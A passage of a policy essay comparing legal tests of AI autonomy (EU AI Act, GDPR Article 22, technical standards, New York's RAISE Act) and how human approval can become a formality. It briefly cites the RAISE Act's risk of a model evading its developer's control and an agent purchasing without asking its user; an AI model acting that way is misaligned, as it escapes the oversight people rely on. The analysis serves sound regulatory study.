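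Supporters of the test can reply that the directive deals with reliability separately. Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must undergo realistic testing against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. Changes made after the first operational tests need appropriate testing too, and the department must monitor whether new surroundings require more tests. The tests also cover the weapon's controls and the crew's training, so the operators who are wrong one time in 50 would still come under scrutiny.

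This reply is mostly convincing. Regulators can usually tell from a weapon's design and operating rules whether a person selects the target, even before the weapon is fired. Its failure rate becomes known only after many trials, and it changes with the terrain and the enemy. A rule that used reliability to decide which weapons need testing would be circular, because regulators would have to test the weapons to learn how reliable they are.

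But the directive gives no failure rate that a weapon must meet. It calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and makes an official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds. The waiver for urgent military need also weakens the system because it lifts the senior review. The separate duty to test remains, but a weapon could reach the battlefield without senior officials having checked its test results. Other countries may have no comparable duties, since few are known to carry out even the legal reviews that Article 36 requires. If one of them adopted the American definition without the testing rules, neither the drone that is wrong once in 100 times nor the one that is wrong once in 10,000 would have to pass a test.

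## Human involvement in the EU AI Act, data protection law and technical standards

A rule about weapons can depend on who selected the target, as US Directive 3000.09 does. Most civilian software has no target because it does things like make predictions, write text, rank applicants and place orders, so regulators need a more general measure of human involvement. EU law contains two, with very different thresholds. The AI Act covers systems that work with some independence from people, while Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only when no person takes a real part in a decision.

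### The definition of an AI system

Under Article 3(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is machine-based, works with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It has explicit or implicit objectives, for which it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Act's examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and these must be able to affect a physical or virtual environment.

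Most of this wording comes from the OECD, which revised its definition in 2023. The OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness only in the closing sentence of the revised definition, where it notes that AI systems vary in both. EU legislators moved the two properties into the sentence that determines what the law covers, so they had to decide whether a system must have them.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat autonomy as a necessary part of the definition and adaptiveness as optional. The Commission published them in February 2025. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) noted in April that the Commission had not yet formally adopted them, which it did in July. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

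An explanatory note to the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and an ability to operate without human intervention. The Commission concludes that this excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. An electric drill that turns only while someone squeezes the trigger would be an example.

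The threshold for autonomy is very low. A system that waits for a person to type something still has enough autonomy if it produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. On that reading, a pocket calculator qualifies, because the user who types 37 × 48 does not specify the answer, 1,776. The housing office's chatbot also qualifies, because it writes the drafts itself, even though a clerk approves every reply.

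Since autonomy excludes so little, the inference requirement has to distinguish AI from other software. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring mainly to how developers built the system. Developers may have used machine learning, which derives a model from data, or logic- and knowledge-based methods, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that experts encoded. The Act does not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

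### The systems the Commission leaves out

The Commission describes four groups of software that fall outside the definition even though some of them can infer in a narrow way.

| Group | Example | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data processing | A database query that finds last month's buyers, or a standard spreadsheet | It follows fixed human instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling |
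| Help with mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that speeds up a weather simulation or shares out satellite bandwidth | It makes an established method run more efficiently |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by formula | It applies predefined rules and does not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | A forecast that tomorrow will be as warm as last week's average | A basic statistical rule can achieve the same performance |

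These lines are hard to apply. The chess program does not count as AI, but the Commission says that early expert systems for medical diagnosis do, along with "search and optimisation methods" in general. Both the chess program and the expert systems apply human-written rules to situations that the people who wrote them had not listed. The seller of a program that plans hospital rotas by searching through possible timetables could find support for classifying it as AI or for excluding it.

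The exclusion for simple prediction is stranger, because it depends on how well a system performs. If a firm trains a model on ten years of job applications and it predicts success no better than a simple average, then on a literal reading the model falls outside the Act because it performs poorly. Schuett made the same complaint about definitions that exclude a self-driving car because it fails to recognise pedestrians.

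The Commission can partly answer the criticism that the definition is too broad. It expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, because the duties attach mainly to prohibited practices, listed high-risk uses and a few cases where users must be told that they are dealing with AI. Including a harmless system therefore requires little of its maker beyond the time it takes to check. Excluding a harmful one is more serious, because the prohibitions do not apply to software outside the definition.

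The guidelines also advise providers to consider how independently a system works when they design human oversight and other safeguards. Grading systems this way seems a better use of autonomy, since nearly every program has it to some extent.

### Whether varying output matters

The Commission mentions different results for the "same inputs" only where it explains adaptiveness. A system that has learned in use may respond differently than it did before. This compares an earlier version of a system with a later one, not two runs of the same version, and the Act does not require adaptiveness. An image classifier that has stopped learning and always gives the same label to the same picture is an AI system, while a raffle program that draws tickets by a rule someone wrote is not, even though its results vary from run to run.

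The Commission's guidelines exclude some simple systems from the definition of an AI system because of their limited capacity to "analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". This phrase need not imply nondeterminism, since a deterministic system can also adjust its output to patterns in the data. A spam filter does this when it blocks one email and lets another through, even if it would treat each the same way tomorrow.

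The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislators' reasons for the changes, which include a narrower definition of "safety component" and new definitions of small and medium-sized companies. Nothing in the recitals indicates a change to the definition of an AI system.

The amendment did add a rule under which repeatable output makes a system more likely to be covered, the opposite of a nondeterminism test. The rule bans AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans systems for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. An image generator that produces such a picture whenever a user types a certain phrase is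 therefore easier to bring under the ban than one that did so once by chance.

This makes sense because a provider is more likely to find and prevent a failure that recurs. "Reproducible" probably means that users can obtain the same kind of image again. If it meant that the system must produce the identical image each time, a provider could escape the ban by leaving sampling on. A legislature can therefore use repeatability in a rule about harm without using it to define AI.

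### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The wording does not refer to AI or to any technique, so it applies to a formula in a spreadsheet as well as to a neural network. Robodebt's averaging formula would probably count as basic data processing under the AI Act, but a fully automatic debt notice based on the same formula could fall under Article 22.

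There are three exceptions. An organisation may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide who makes such a decision when several companies are involved. A woman identified as OQ had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, because these were trade secrets.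 It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

The CJEU considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. As for the effects, the German court had found that a bank that receives a low score refuses the loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

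The court's main reason was that the opposite answer would create a risk of "circumventing" Article 22. If only the bank were treated as deciding to refuse a loan, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally would not have the information. The court also held that the article is a prohibition, so a company can break it even if the person affected never complains.

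It is less clear how strongly a bank has to rely on the score for the score to count as a decision. Suppose loan officers refuse 70% of applicants with low scores, or 95% of them after reading each file. A high refusal rate does not prove that the officers follow the score blindly, because if the score is accurate, an officer who never saw it might refuse most of the same people. The supplier's position also depends on how its customers use the score. If one bank follows it automatically and another treats it as one factor among ten, the same score may be a decision at the first bank and only advice at the second.

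In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that could change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that they would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states have resisted this change. According to the Council of the European Union's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026), a draft from April kept the prohibition but clarified the exception for contracts. Under that draft, an online lender could rely on the exception even if its staff could process the application by hand. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that the Council had agreed its position on the whole package, and that final negotiations could begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own.

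### Technical standards

Engineers' definitions differ even more than the legal ones. In 2020, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* defined autonomy as the ability to work for sustained periods without human intervention. The definition in their 2022 standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, is much stricter. It requires that a system be able to modify "its intended domain of use or goal" without external intervention, control or oversight, as quoted in *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt.

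Hardly any product on sale meets the ISO/IEC 22989 definition. A driverless taxi finds its own way through traffic, but it does not switch itself to delivering parcels, and the company's purchasing agent does not move itself into another line of business. bidt points out that the definition contradicts several others in which a person sets the goal. The German engineering academy acatech, for example, calls a system autonomous if it reaches a predetermined goal independently and adapts to the situation, without human control or detailed programming. A law that adopted the ISO/IEC definition would cover almost nothing, much like the UK's former requirement that a weapon understand its commander's intent.

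SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5 in its standard J3016. According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the level depends on who does the driving, in which conditions the system can drive, and who takes over when it cannot continue. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must take over when the system signals. A level 4 car, such as a robotaxi limited to one city, can reach a safe stop without help. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the car can drive.

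SAE advises against calling any of these cars "autonomous" because the word suggests that the car governs itself, whereas many systems depend on outside data or instructions. Similarly, bidt says that "automated" properly describes the activity of driving, not the vehicle. A single label for the whole car would be misleading, since a car may drive itself on the motorway but need a human driver in the city.

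The Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, plan and act to achieve goals assigned by an operator or another system. The framework measures independence from people, but according to Cihon and colleagues, NIST's guidance also considers the complexity of the mission and the difficulty of the environment. A robot vacuum cleaner in an empty room and a rescue robot in a collapsed building might both work for an hour without help, but the rescue robot would rank higher.

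The EU's Machinery Regulation has a narrower definition, for "autonomous mobile machinery" such as a driverless tractor. The machine must have a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction. bidt objects that a tractor whose emergency brake fails would then no longer count as autonomous, when it would be more natural to call it unsafe.

| Text | Main condition | Effect if a person must approve every output or action |
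|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Some independence from people, and inference | The system is still covered |
| OECD | Inference; autonomy can vary | The system still counts as AI |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects | The decision is outside the article if the approval is meaningful |
| Machinery Regulation | Essential safety functions work without a permanent operator | The machine is not autonomous if those functions depend on the person |
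| ISO/IEC 22989 | The system can change its own domain of use or goal | The system is not autonomous |
| SAE J3016 | Who drives, where, and who takes over | The car has a low level of automation |
| ALFUS | Ability to achieve assigned goals, given the mission and environment | The system has little independence from people |

A deterministic system could meet the main condition in every row. The texts differ in how much effect a person's approval has, so it is important to know when that approval is real.

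### When a review is meaningful

European data protection authorities have tried to define what counts as human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Article 29 Working Party, their former joint advisory body, issued the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The Spanish authority (AEPD) explains and develops them in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Under the Guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatic results without any actual influence on them, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data.

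The AEPD turns this into four things to check. The reviewer needs the formal power to change the outcome, which a prison officer carrying out a judge's parole decision lacks. They need the training to question the outcome, so a specialist should review an automated diagnosis in that specialty. They have to be free from pressure, for example from an employer that paid a lot for the software or limits how often staff may overrule it. They also need the means to do the review, including information, tools and time.

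Time is the easiest of these to calculate. The AEPD imagines an employee who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. That is 10,000 pages, or about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour day. At that speed, the review would not be meaningful, however much training or authority the employee had.

Even a careful reviewer may not reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose a lender's system decides 1,000 applications and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer who catches half of these leaves 10. But if she also wrongly overturns 1% of the 980 correct decisions, she adds about 10 new mistakes, and the total is again about 20. As the system becomes more accurate, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions that she could wrongly overturn.

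Her review could still be useful if the mistakes she catches are the worst ones, or if applicants can give her information the system did not have. In the Working Party's example of a decision that is not solely automated, the person similarly "takes account of other factors" before deciding. A reviewer who sees only the system's data and its answer can contribute much less.

An inspector can test how well a reviewer catches the system's errors by adding deliberately wrong cases to the queue, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. If the reviewer misses all ten planted errors, the inspector can be 95% confident that the reviewer catches fewer than 26% of errors like those. The inspector can't measure this from how often the reviewer agrees with the system. If the system is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 98% of the time, and a reviewer who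 approves everything agrees 100% of the time. In a sample of 100 decisions, even the perfect reviewer would have nothing to overturn about 13% of the time.

Rule-makers have reason to measure how well people oversee automated systems instead of assuming it. In the Boeing 737 MAX case, the guideline on pilots' reaction times proved too optimistic. The same concern now appears in data protection. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a non-binding report in which the EU's data protection supervisor identifies common flawed assumptions about human oversight and sets out practical safeguards.

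### Inspecting an agent's code

An inspector could also look at how developers have built a system to involve people. Cihon and colleagues tried this on agents built with AutoGen, an open-source framework that connects language models to tools and to one another. Three researchers read the source code of ten applications and rated each application on five attributes, using three levels per attribute. Reading the code avoids the cost and danger of running the agents in a test.

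| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at the highest level | Agreement between raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to both the internet and the host machine | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Interactions between agents follow a fixed order | Interactions have no set end | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
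| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance. It equals the difference between observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Across all five attributes, kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial.

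The raters agreed well about human involvement but much less about what actions an agent could take, partly because developers can add their own tools that don't appear in the framework's settings. The kappa for actions may also be low because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when most applications fall in one category. If eight applications in ten belong in one category and two in another, raters who guess in those proportions agree 68% of the time. Actual agreement of 78% then gives a kappa of only 0.31, compared with 0.63 if chance agreement were 40%.

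Varying behaviour plays a small part in this scheme. An agent rates lower on orchestration if its developer fixed the flow of interactions in advance, and higher if the flow can change from run to run. This rating concerns who decides the sequence of steps, so an agent with a fixed sequence could word its answers differently every time without moving up a level.

The separate ratings are useful because an application can be high on one attribute and low on another, which a single score would hide. GPT-Academic always consulted the user but could run arbitrary code and had broad access to its surroundings. Letta never consulted the user but gave users a good view of what it was doing. Which is more autonomous depends on whether one cares about permission or supervision.

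AutoGen has a setting that determines whether an agent asks a person after every step, only when it may be time to stop, or never. The setting is as easy to change as a language model's temperature, and an inspector can read it in seconds, but it doesn't fully show how much a person is involved. An agent set to ask after every step may treat silence as permission and continue after a delay if its developer has also given it an automatic reply. An agent that consults the user may also direct others that never do. In two of the ten applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one agent involved a person but the agents that carried out the work did not.

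Cihon and colleagues also ask how to compare an agent that needs approval after each mouse click with one that tries several ways of finding information before asking for approval. Counting approvals is a poor way to compare them, because a hundred clicks on a search page may matter less than one click on "pay". An inspector would have to know which actions the agent takes before each request for approval.

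The seven applications that never consulted the user show how developers had configured their products, not how often people let agents act without approval. If a product is configurable, most of its customers may change the initial setting. The applications were also a small selection from a single framework, and code inspection can't reveal how attentive or competent a user is. Code inspection seems well suited to finding systems with no human approval, but less suited to judging approval where it exists.

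### Observing behaviour

Someone who has no access to the code could try to infer autonomy from what a system does. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, argues that existing measures depend on knowing the system's goals and design, which an outsider who meets an unfamiliar drone or vehicle does not. Among the measures he reviews is one by Meakin from 2021, which is based on this ratio:

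independence = (changes the system makes to its environment − interactions by a supervisor) / changes the system makes to its environment

If the company's purchasing agent places 200 orders and a manager steps in on 10, the ratio of orders placed without human interaction is 190/200, or 95%. If the manager instead clicks "approve" on all 200 without reading them, and each click counts as an interaction, the ratio falls to zero, although the agent still chooses every order. A manager who reads all 200 and steps in only to correct 10 would keep the ratio at 95%, despite supervising far more closely than the one who approves everything unread.

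Pittman instead proposes that an observer record the system's sequence of actions and compare it with a stored sequence for a human. The measure is the edit distance, the number of changes needed to make one sequence match the other. For example, a car that signals twice, brakes and turns is one change away from a driver who signals once, brakes and turns. A table converts the distance into a minimum level of autonomy from 1 to 5. Pittman presents this as a theoretical framework and reports no trial of it.

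The basic problem with the idea is that a driverless car that copied a human perfectly would have a distance of zero and so get the lowest level, while a person who steered a remote-controlled car erratically might get a high one. Pittman says observation can establish only a minimum, so the driverless car's low rating is not strictly false, but it is no use to a regulator. Two delivery robots could move down a street identically, one under software control and the other with an operator watching through its camera. Human involvement depends on what people do as well as what machines do, so an observer who sees only the machine may be unable to detect it.

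### Approval in name only

All this strengthens the main objection to using human involvement as a legal test, which is that a firm can escape the rules by paying a clerk to click "approve". This may cost less than compliance, and it makes the people affected no safer. They may even be worse off if the firm can then blame the clerk for the system's mistakes.

One reply is to look at the substance of the review, as the Working Party and the AEPD do. This catches the employee with 21 pages to read every minute, but it makes the test less precise because firms and officials have to judge matters of degree. A firm that allows its clerks four minutes for each loan application can't be sure whether Article 22 applies, though a five-second review is almost certainly a formality and an hour-long one almost certainly is not. The Working Party eases the problem a little in its guidelines by telling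 organisations to record the degree and stage of human involvement when they assess the risks of their data processing. An inspector can then compare the record with staff numbers and workloads.

The SCHUFA ruling instead treats the automatic result as the decision if what follows depends strongly on it, so a credit agency can't avoid its duties by pointing to a person at the bank. But the case involved separate companies, and the court relied partly on the bank's inability to explain the score. If a bank calculates the score itself and its own clerk approves the refusal, that problem does not arise in the same way, and the customer would probably have to show that the clerk's approval was not meaningful.

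A legislature can also set the threshold for autonomy so low that human approval of outputs makes no difference, as the AI Act does. A firm can't take its chatbot out of the Act by having a clerk read the drafts, because the chatbot still generates them with some independence. This makes evasion very difficult, but only because the threshold excludes few systems. A calculator also meets it, so the Act needs inference to define AI and a list of uses to decide who has serious duties.

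Article 22 sets a demanding test of human involvement but doesn't cover calculators, because it applies only to decisions that significantly affect someone. That combination seems the more useful model for a law about decisions, since it covers simple formulas that the AI Act leaves out and protects people when nobody has considered their case. It is hard to enforce, however, because a refused applicant usually can't tell whether anyone read the file. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and it took until December 2023 to establish that a credit score could count as an automated decision.

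## The four tests applied to the same cases, and the option of using none

The five cases from the start show how well the test of human involvement works and how the other three tests compare with it. The test is applied here without the GDPR's second condition, a significant effect on someone.

### Scoring the five cases

The results depend on how a statute words each test, so the table rests on four assumptions:

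- Variable output: the rule compares runs with the same instruction, stored data and tool results, but not the same seed. With sampling off, the purchasing agent runs on a server whose arithmetic does not depend on other users' requests.
- Adaptivity: none of the five systems retrains itself or saves memories.
- Goal-directedness: the rule covers a system that puts together its own series of actions to reach a result.
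- Human involvement: the rule covers a system whose decision takes effect before any person has properly reviewed it.

| Case | Variable output | Adaptivity | Goal-directedness | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit lottery | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, if the decision is the tax bill |
| Benefits debt notices | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
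| Drone with deterministic planner | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Purchasing agent, sampling on | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Purchasing agent, sampling off | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Housing chatbot | Covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered, if the clerk really reads the drafts |

The audit lottery does little harm. An honest taxpayer loses a few days, and a human auditor decides whether anyone owes more tax. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, sets a similar limit. The system "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own. The lottery builds such a queue. If the law treated selection for audit as a decision in itself, the human involvement test would cover the lottery too, because nobody approves the draw.

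Of the four tests, only human involvement covers the benefits program. The other three exclude it because its output never varies for the same input, it never learns, and it does not choose any means. Yet a wrong rule in the program could send false debts to hundreds of thousands of people, as Robodebt did.

The drone can kill people, and nobody can undo a mistaken strike. The variable-output test excludes it because its planner is deterministic. The goal-directedness test covers it if the planner builds its own lines of attack, but might not if the planner picks from a list that engineers wrote. The human-involvement test doesn't depend on how the planner works.

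The purchasing agent can lose the company the same amount of money with sampling on or off. The variable-output test covers it only with sampling on, unless it runs on an ordinary shared server, where other users' requests can change its answers even with sampling off. If the agent saved notes about past orders, the adaptivity test might cover it too.

The chatbot might draft a reply that wrongly tells a tenant the housing office won't pay for a repair. A clerk who reads the draft can correct it, but if the clerk approves everything unread, the human-involvement test counts the chatbot as autonomous. The goal-directedness test probably doesn't, because the chatbot takes no series of actions, though one could say that it chooses words as a means to an end.

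Suppose the benefits program, the drone and the agent need regulation, while the lottery and the chatbot with an attentive clerk do not. The human involvement test then gives the right answer in all six rows, goal-directedness in five, adaptivity in two and variable output in one. Adaptivity covers none of the cases, so it is right only about those that need no regulation.

Human involvement gets a perfect score partly because none of the five is a harmless machine that works alone. Adding a thermostat and a deterministic spam filter, both of which it wrongly covers, lowers its score to six out of eight and raises that of goal-directedness to seven. But a simple count gives missing Robodebt the same weight as regulating a thermostat. Human involvement seems to be the best of the four at including dangerous systems, but it needs another criterion to exclude harmless ones.

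### Switching off sampling and adding an approval step

Firms can change the result of two of these tests with a setting. A provider can switch off sampling, and an operator can add or remove an approval step.

Suppose the purchasing agent faces 1,000 purchases that it should check with its user first. In the earlier example, the model scored "buy" above "ask", so with sampling at a temperature of 1 it buys without asking about 731 times. With sampling off, it buys without asking all 1,000 times. If the two scores were swapped, turning sampling off would reduce the number of purchases made without asking from about 269 to zero.

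| Change | Wrong purchases before | Wrong purchases after | Test the agent escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling off, "buy" scores higher | 731 | 1,000 | Variable output |
| Sampling off, "ask" scores higher | 269 | 0 | Variable output |
| A manager stops 80% of wrong purchases | 731 | 146 | Human involvement |
| A manager approves everything | 731 | 731 | Human involvement, if formal approval is enough |

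Switching off sampling lets the agent escape the nondeterminism test, whether that makes it safer or more dangerous. Requiring the determinism to be genuine wouldn't help, because an agent that makes the same mistake 1,000 times is genuinely deterministic. A legislature can, however, fix the test of human involvement by requiring genuine approval, for instance by checking whether the manager catches errors that an inspector has planted. A firm could then escape that test only by having a manager who actually prevents wrong purchases. But 146 wrong purchases would still go through, which is a reason not to free the agent from every duty just because someone reviews its orders.

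Without such a check, the law would favour the less careful manager. Reviewing the 1,000 orders for two minutes each takes about 33 hours, while clicking "approve" every two seconds takes about 33 minutes. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human roles in AI systems, classifies any process with a mandatory sign-off as human-in-the-loop, "however routine" the sign-off is. This correctly describes who has to act before an output takes effect, but a scope test that used the same definition would exempt a firm whose manager clicks "approve" every two seconds.

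The legal scholar Paul Weitzel surveyed one hundred definitions of AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he suggests that legislators may have left the required amount of autonomy vague to deter evasion. Under a clear rule, a developer could avoid regulation by having the system present its recommendations so confidently that the average user simply approves them. Vagueness makes this riskier for the developer, but it also leaves honest firms unsure whether the law applies to them.

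Approval can also become empty when no one intends to evade the law. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every decision is the strongest form of control but turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a Dutch tool for assessing eligibility for benefits. A public register of algorithms describes Avola as decision support, with caseworkers having the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers or their managers may come to treat the tool's logic as objective.

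An operator can also remove an approval step after the sale. If the housing office lets its chatbot send replies directly, tenants lose the clerk's check even though the provider has changed nothing. A duty that depends on human involvement therefore has to fall at least partly on the operator.

### Regulation by use

A legislature could avoid these problems by leaving the machine's behaviour out of the scope test, for example by listing the uses that need regulation instead. As Weitzel explains, the EU AI Act's high-risk uses include grading exams, evaluating employees, assessing creditworthiness and dispatching emergency services. They also include public authorities' use of AI to "evaluate the eligibility of natural persons" for essential benefits. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, test the systems before launch, keep event logs and design the systems so that people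 can oversee them effectively.

This brings the benefits program close to the strictest duties, but they probably don't apply to it. The use is on the list, but the Act applies only to AI systems, and the Commission excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A law that listed uses without requiring AI would cover the program. The purchasing agent is an AI system, but buying stationery is not a listed use. The drone falls outside the Act because the Act exempts systems for exclusively military purposes.

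New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools, covers them based on both their use and their influence on a decision. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the law applies to certain computational tools that substantially assist or replace discretionary decisions about hiring and promotion. Having a manager approve a tool's ranking may not exempt an employer, because the tool can still substantially assist the manager's decision.

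Use is harder to change than a sampling setting. If an agency stops using a program to issue debt notices, the program stops creating false debts. But firms can change how they describe a use. The AI Act's list refers to what a system is "intended" to do, and Weitzel notes that the Act exempts some systems that only perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants might describe the ranking as preparation for the real decision.

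A list can also become outdated. Reed and colleagues consider the AI Act both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Its fixed procedures might suit credit scoring at a bank but not content moderation, and it doesn't cover risks that nobody anticipated in 2024. General-purpose agents make a list harder to keep current, because the company could ask its purchasing agent to screen job applicants without installing anything new.

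### Regulation by computing power and revenue

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers based on their revenue and the computing power they use. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed amendments in March that align the RAISE Act with SB 53, effective 1 January 2027.

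Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this total includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below the limit by splitting the training into stages. The strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The RAISE Act also adds together the revenue of affiliated companies.

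Computing power is a fact about the model but not about how it behaves. Developers can calculate it, and officials can check it from records without deciding what autonomy means. But the exact limits are political judgements. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. A developer with revenue of $300 million would have moved out of the stricter group without changing its model.

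Such laws suit risks that come mainly from the most powerful models, but they don't help with most of the five cases. Robodebt needed hardly any computing power. The developer of the purchasing agent's model may well have duties under both laws, but the company doesn't acquire any by giving the agent access to its bank account. Weitzel adds that a numerical threshold requires legislators to predict which measurements will identify powerful systems in the future.

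### Regulation by conduct and consequence

Casey and Lemley want laws to "regulate verbs, not nouns", which means regulating behaviour instead of kinds of machine. They argue that California defined social media bots so broadly that a person with a smartphone might count as one. Federal vehicle safety standards presume that only humans can drive, and so may exclude machines that drive better than people.

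A commentary on their article in Insurance Journal (2019) gives an example of a law that roughly follows their advice. In 2016 Congress wanted to stop ticket touts from using software to buy up tickets. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act restricted attempts to get around the protections on ticketing websites, rather than defining a "scalper bot". Legislators therefore didn't have to decide how autonomous the software was, or whether it gave the same output twice.

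If a law must distinguish robots from other things, Casey and Lemley would have courts decide case by case, using six criteria for what a machine does. This would avoid statutory definitions that soon become outdated, but it doesn't fit well with the requirement that people know their duties in advance. The maker of a delivery robot might learn only from a court judgment that it should have tested the robot differently.

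The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* takes the more conventional approach of offering legislators ready-made definitions. But it agrees that definitions based on the physical forms of today's robots will soon be obsolete.

A law can also specify outcomes. Reed and colleagues describe data protection and UK financial regulation as outcome-based because, in theory, it doesn't matter why a firm failed to achieve the required result. In their example, the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood AI model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument and held the tax authority responsible for the system it had chosen to use.

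This is a strong point in favour of regulating outcomes, because the authority could not have avoided responsibility by showing that its system was deterministic or autonomous. In practice, though, Reed and colleagues find that such duties soften. Regulators publish guidance and tend to treat firms that follow it more leniently, so the apparently absolute duty becomes closer to due diligence. Penalties for bad outcomes also usually come after someone has suffered harm.

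### Duties that need a trigger

A rule against unsafe driving does not specify when to test a driverless car. Reed and colleagues mention a 2024 UK law that provides for what is effectively a driving test for automated vehicles. If a car later changes how it brakes, the test result no longer applies. So even a law that judges cars only by their driving needs a rule for when to test them again, and that rule has to refer to adaptivity or something like it.

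A law that requires human oversight must also specify when the requirement applies. It can't sensibly give people the right to ask for a human reviewer without considering whether a human has already reviewed their case. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) discusses 19 policies on solely automated decisions. Twelve of them include a right to human intervention, which applies because no person was involved in the decision.

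The RAISE Act uses human involvement in a similar way, although computing power and revenue determine which developers it covers. The text on the New York State Senate website defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The last category is limited to cyberattacks and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This suggests that a property can be useful in a statute even if it would be a poor test of the statute's scope.

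### A mixed design

These examples suggest a law whose application depends on how a system is used and how severe the possible harm is. Each property of the system would then trigger only the duty that addresses it. The overall design is an inference from the five cases, but several of its parts come from existing laws or proposals.

| Feature of the system | Legal effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
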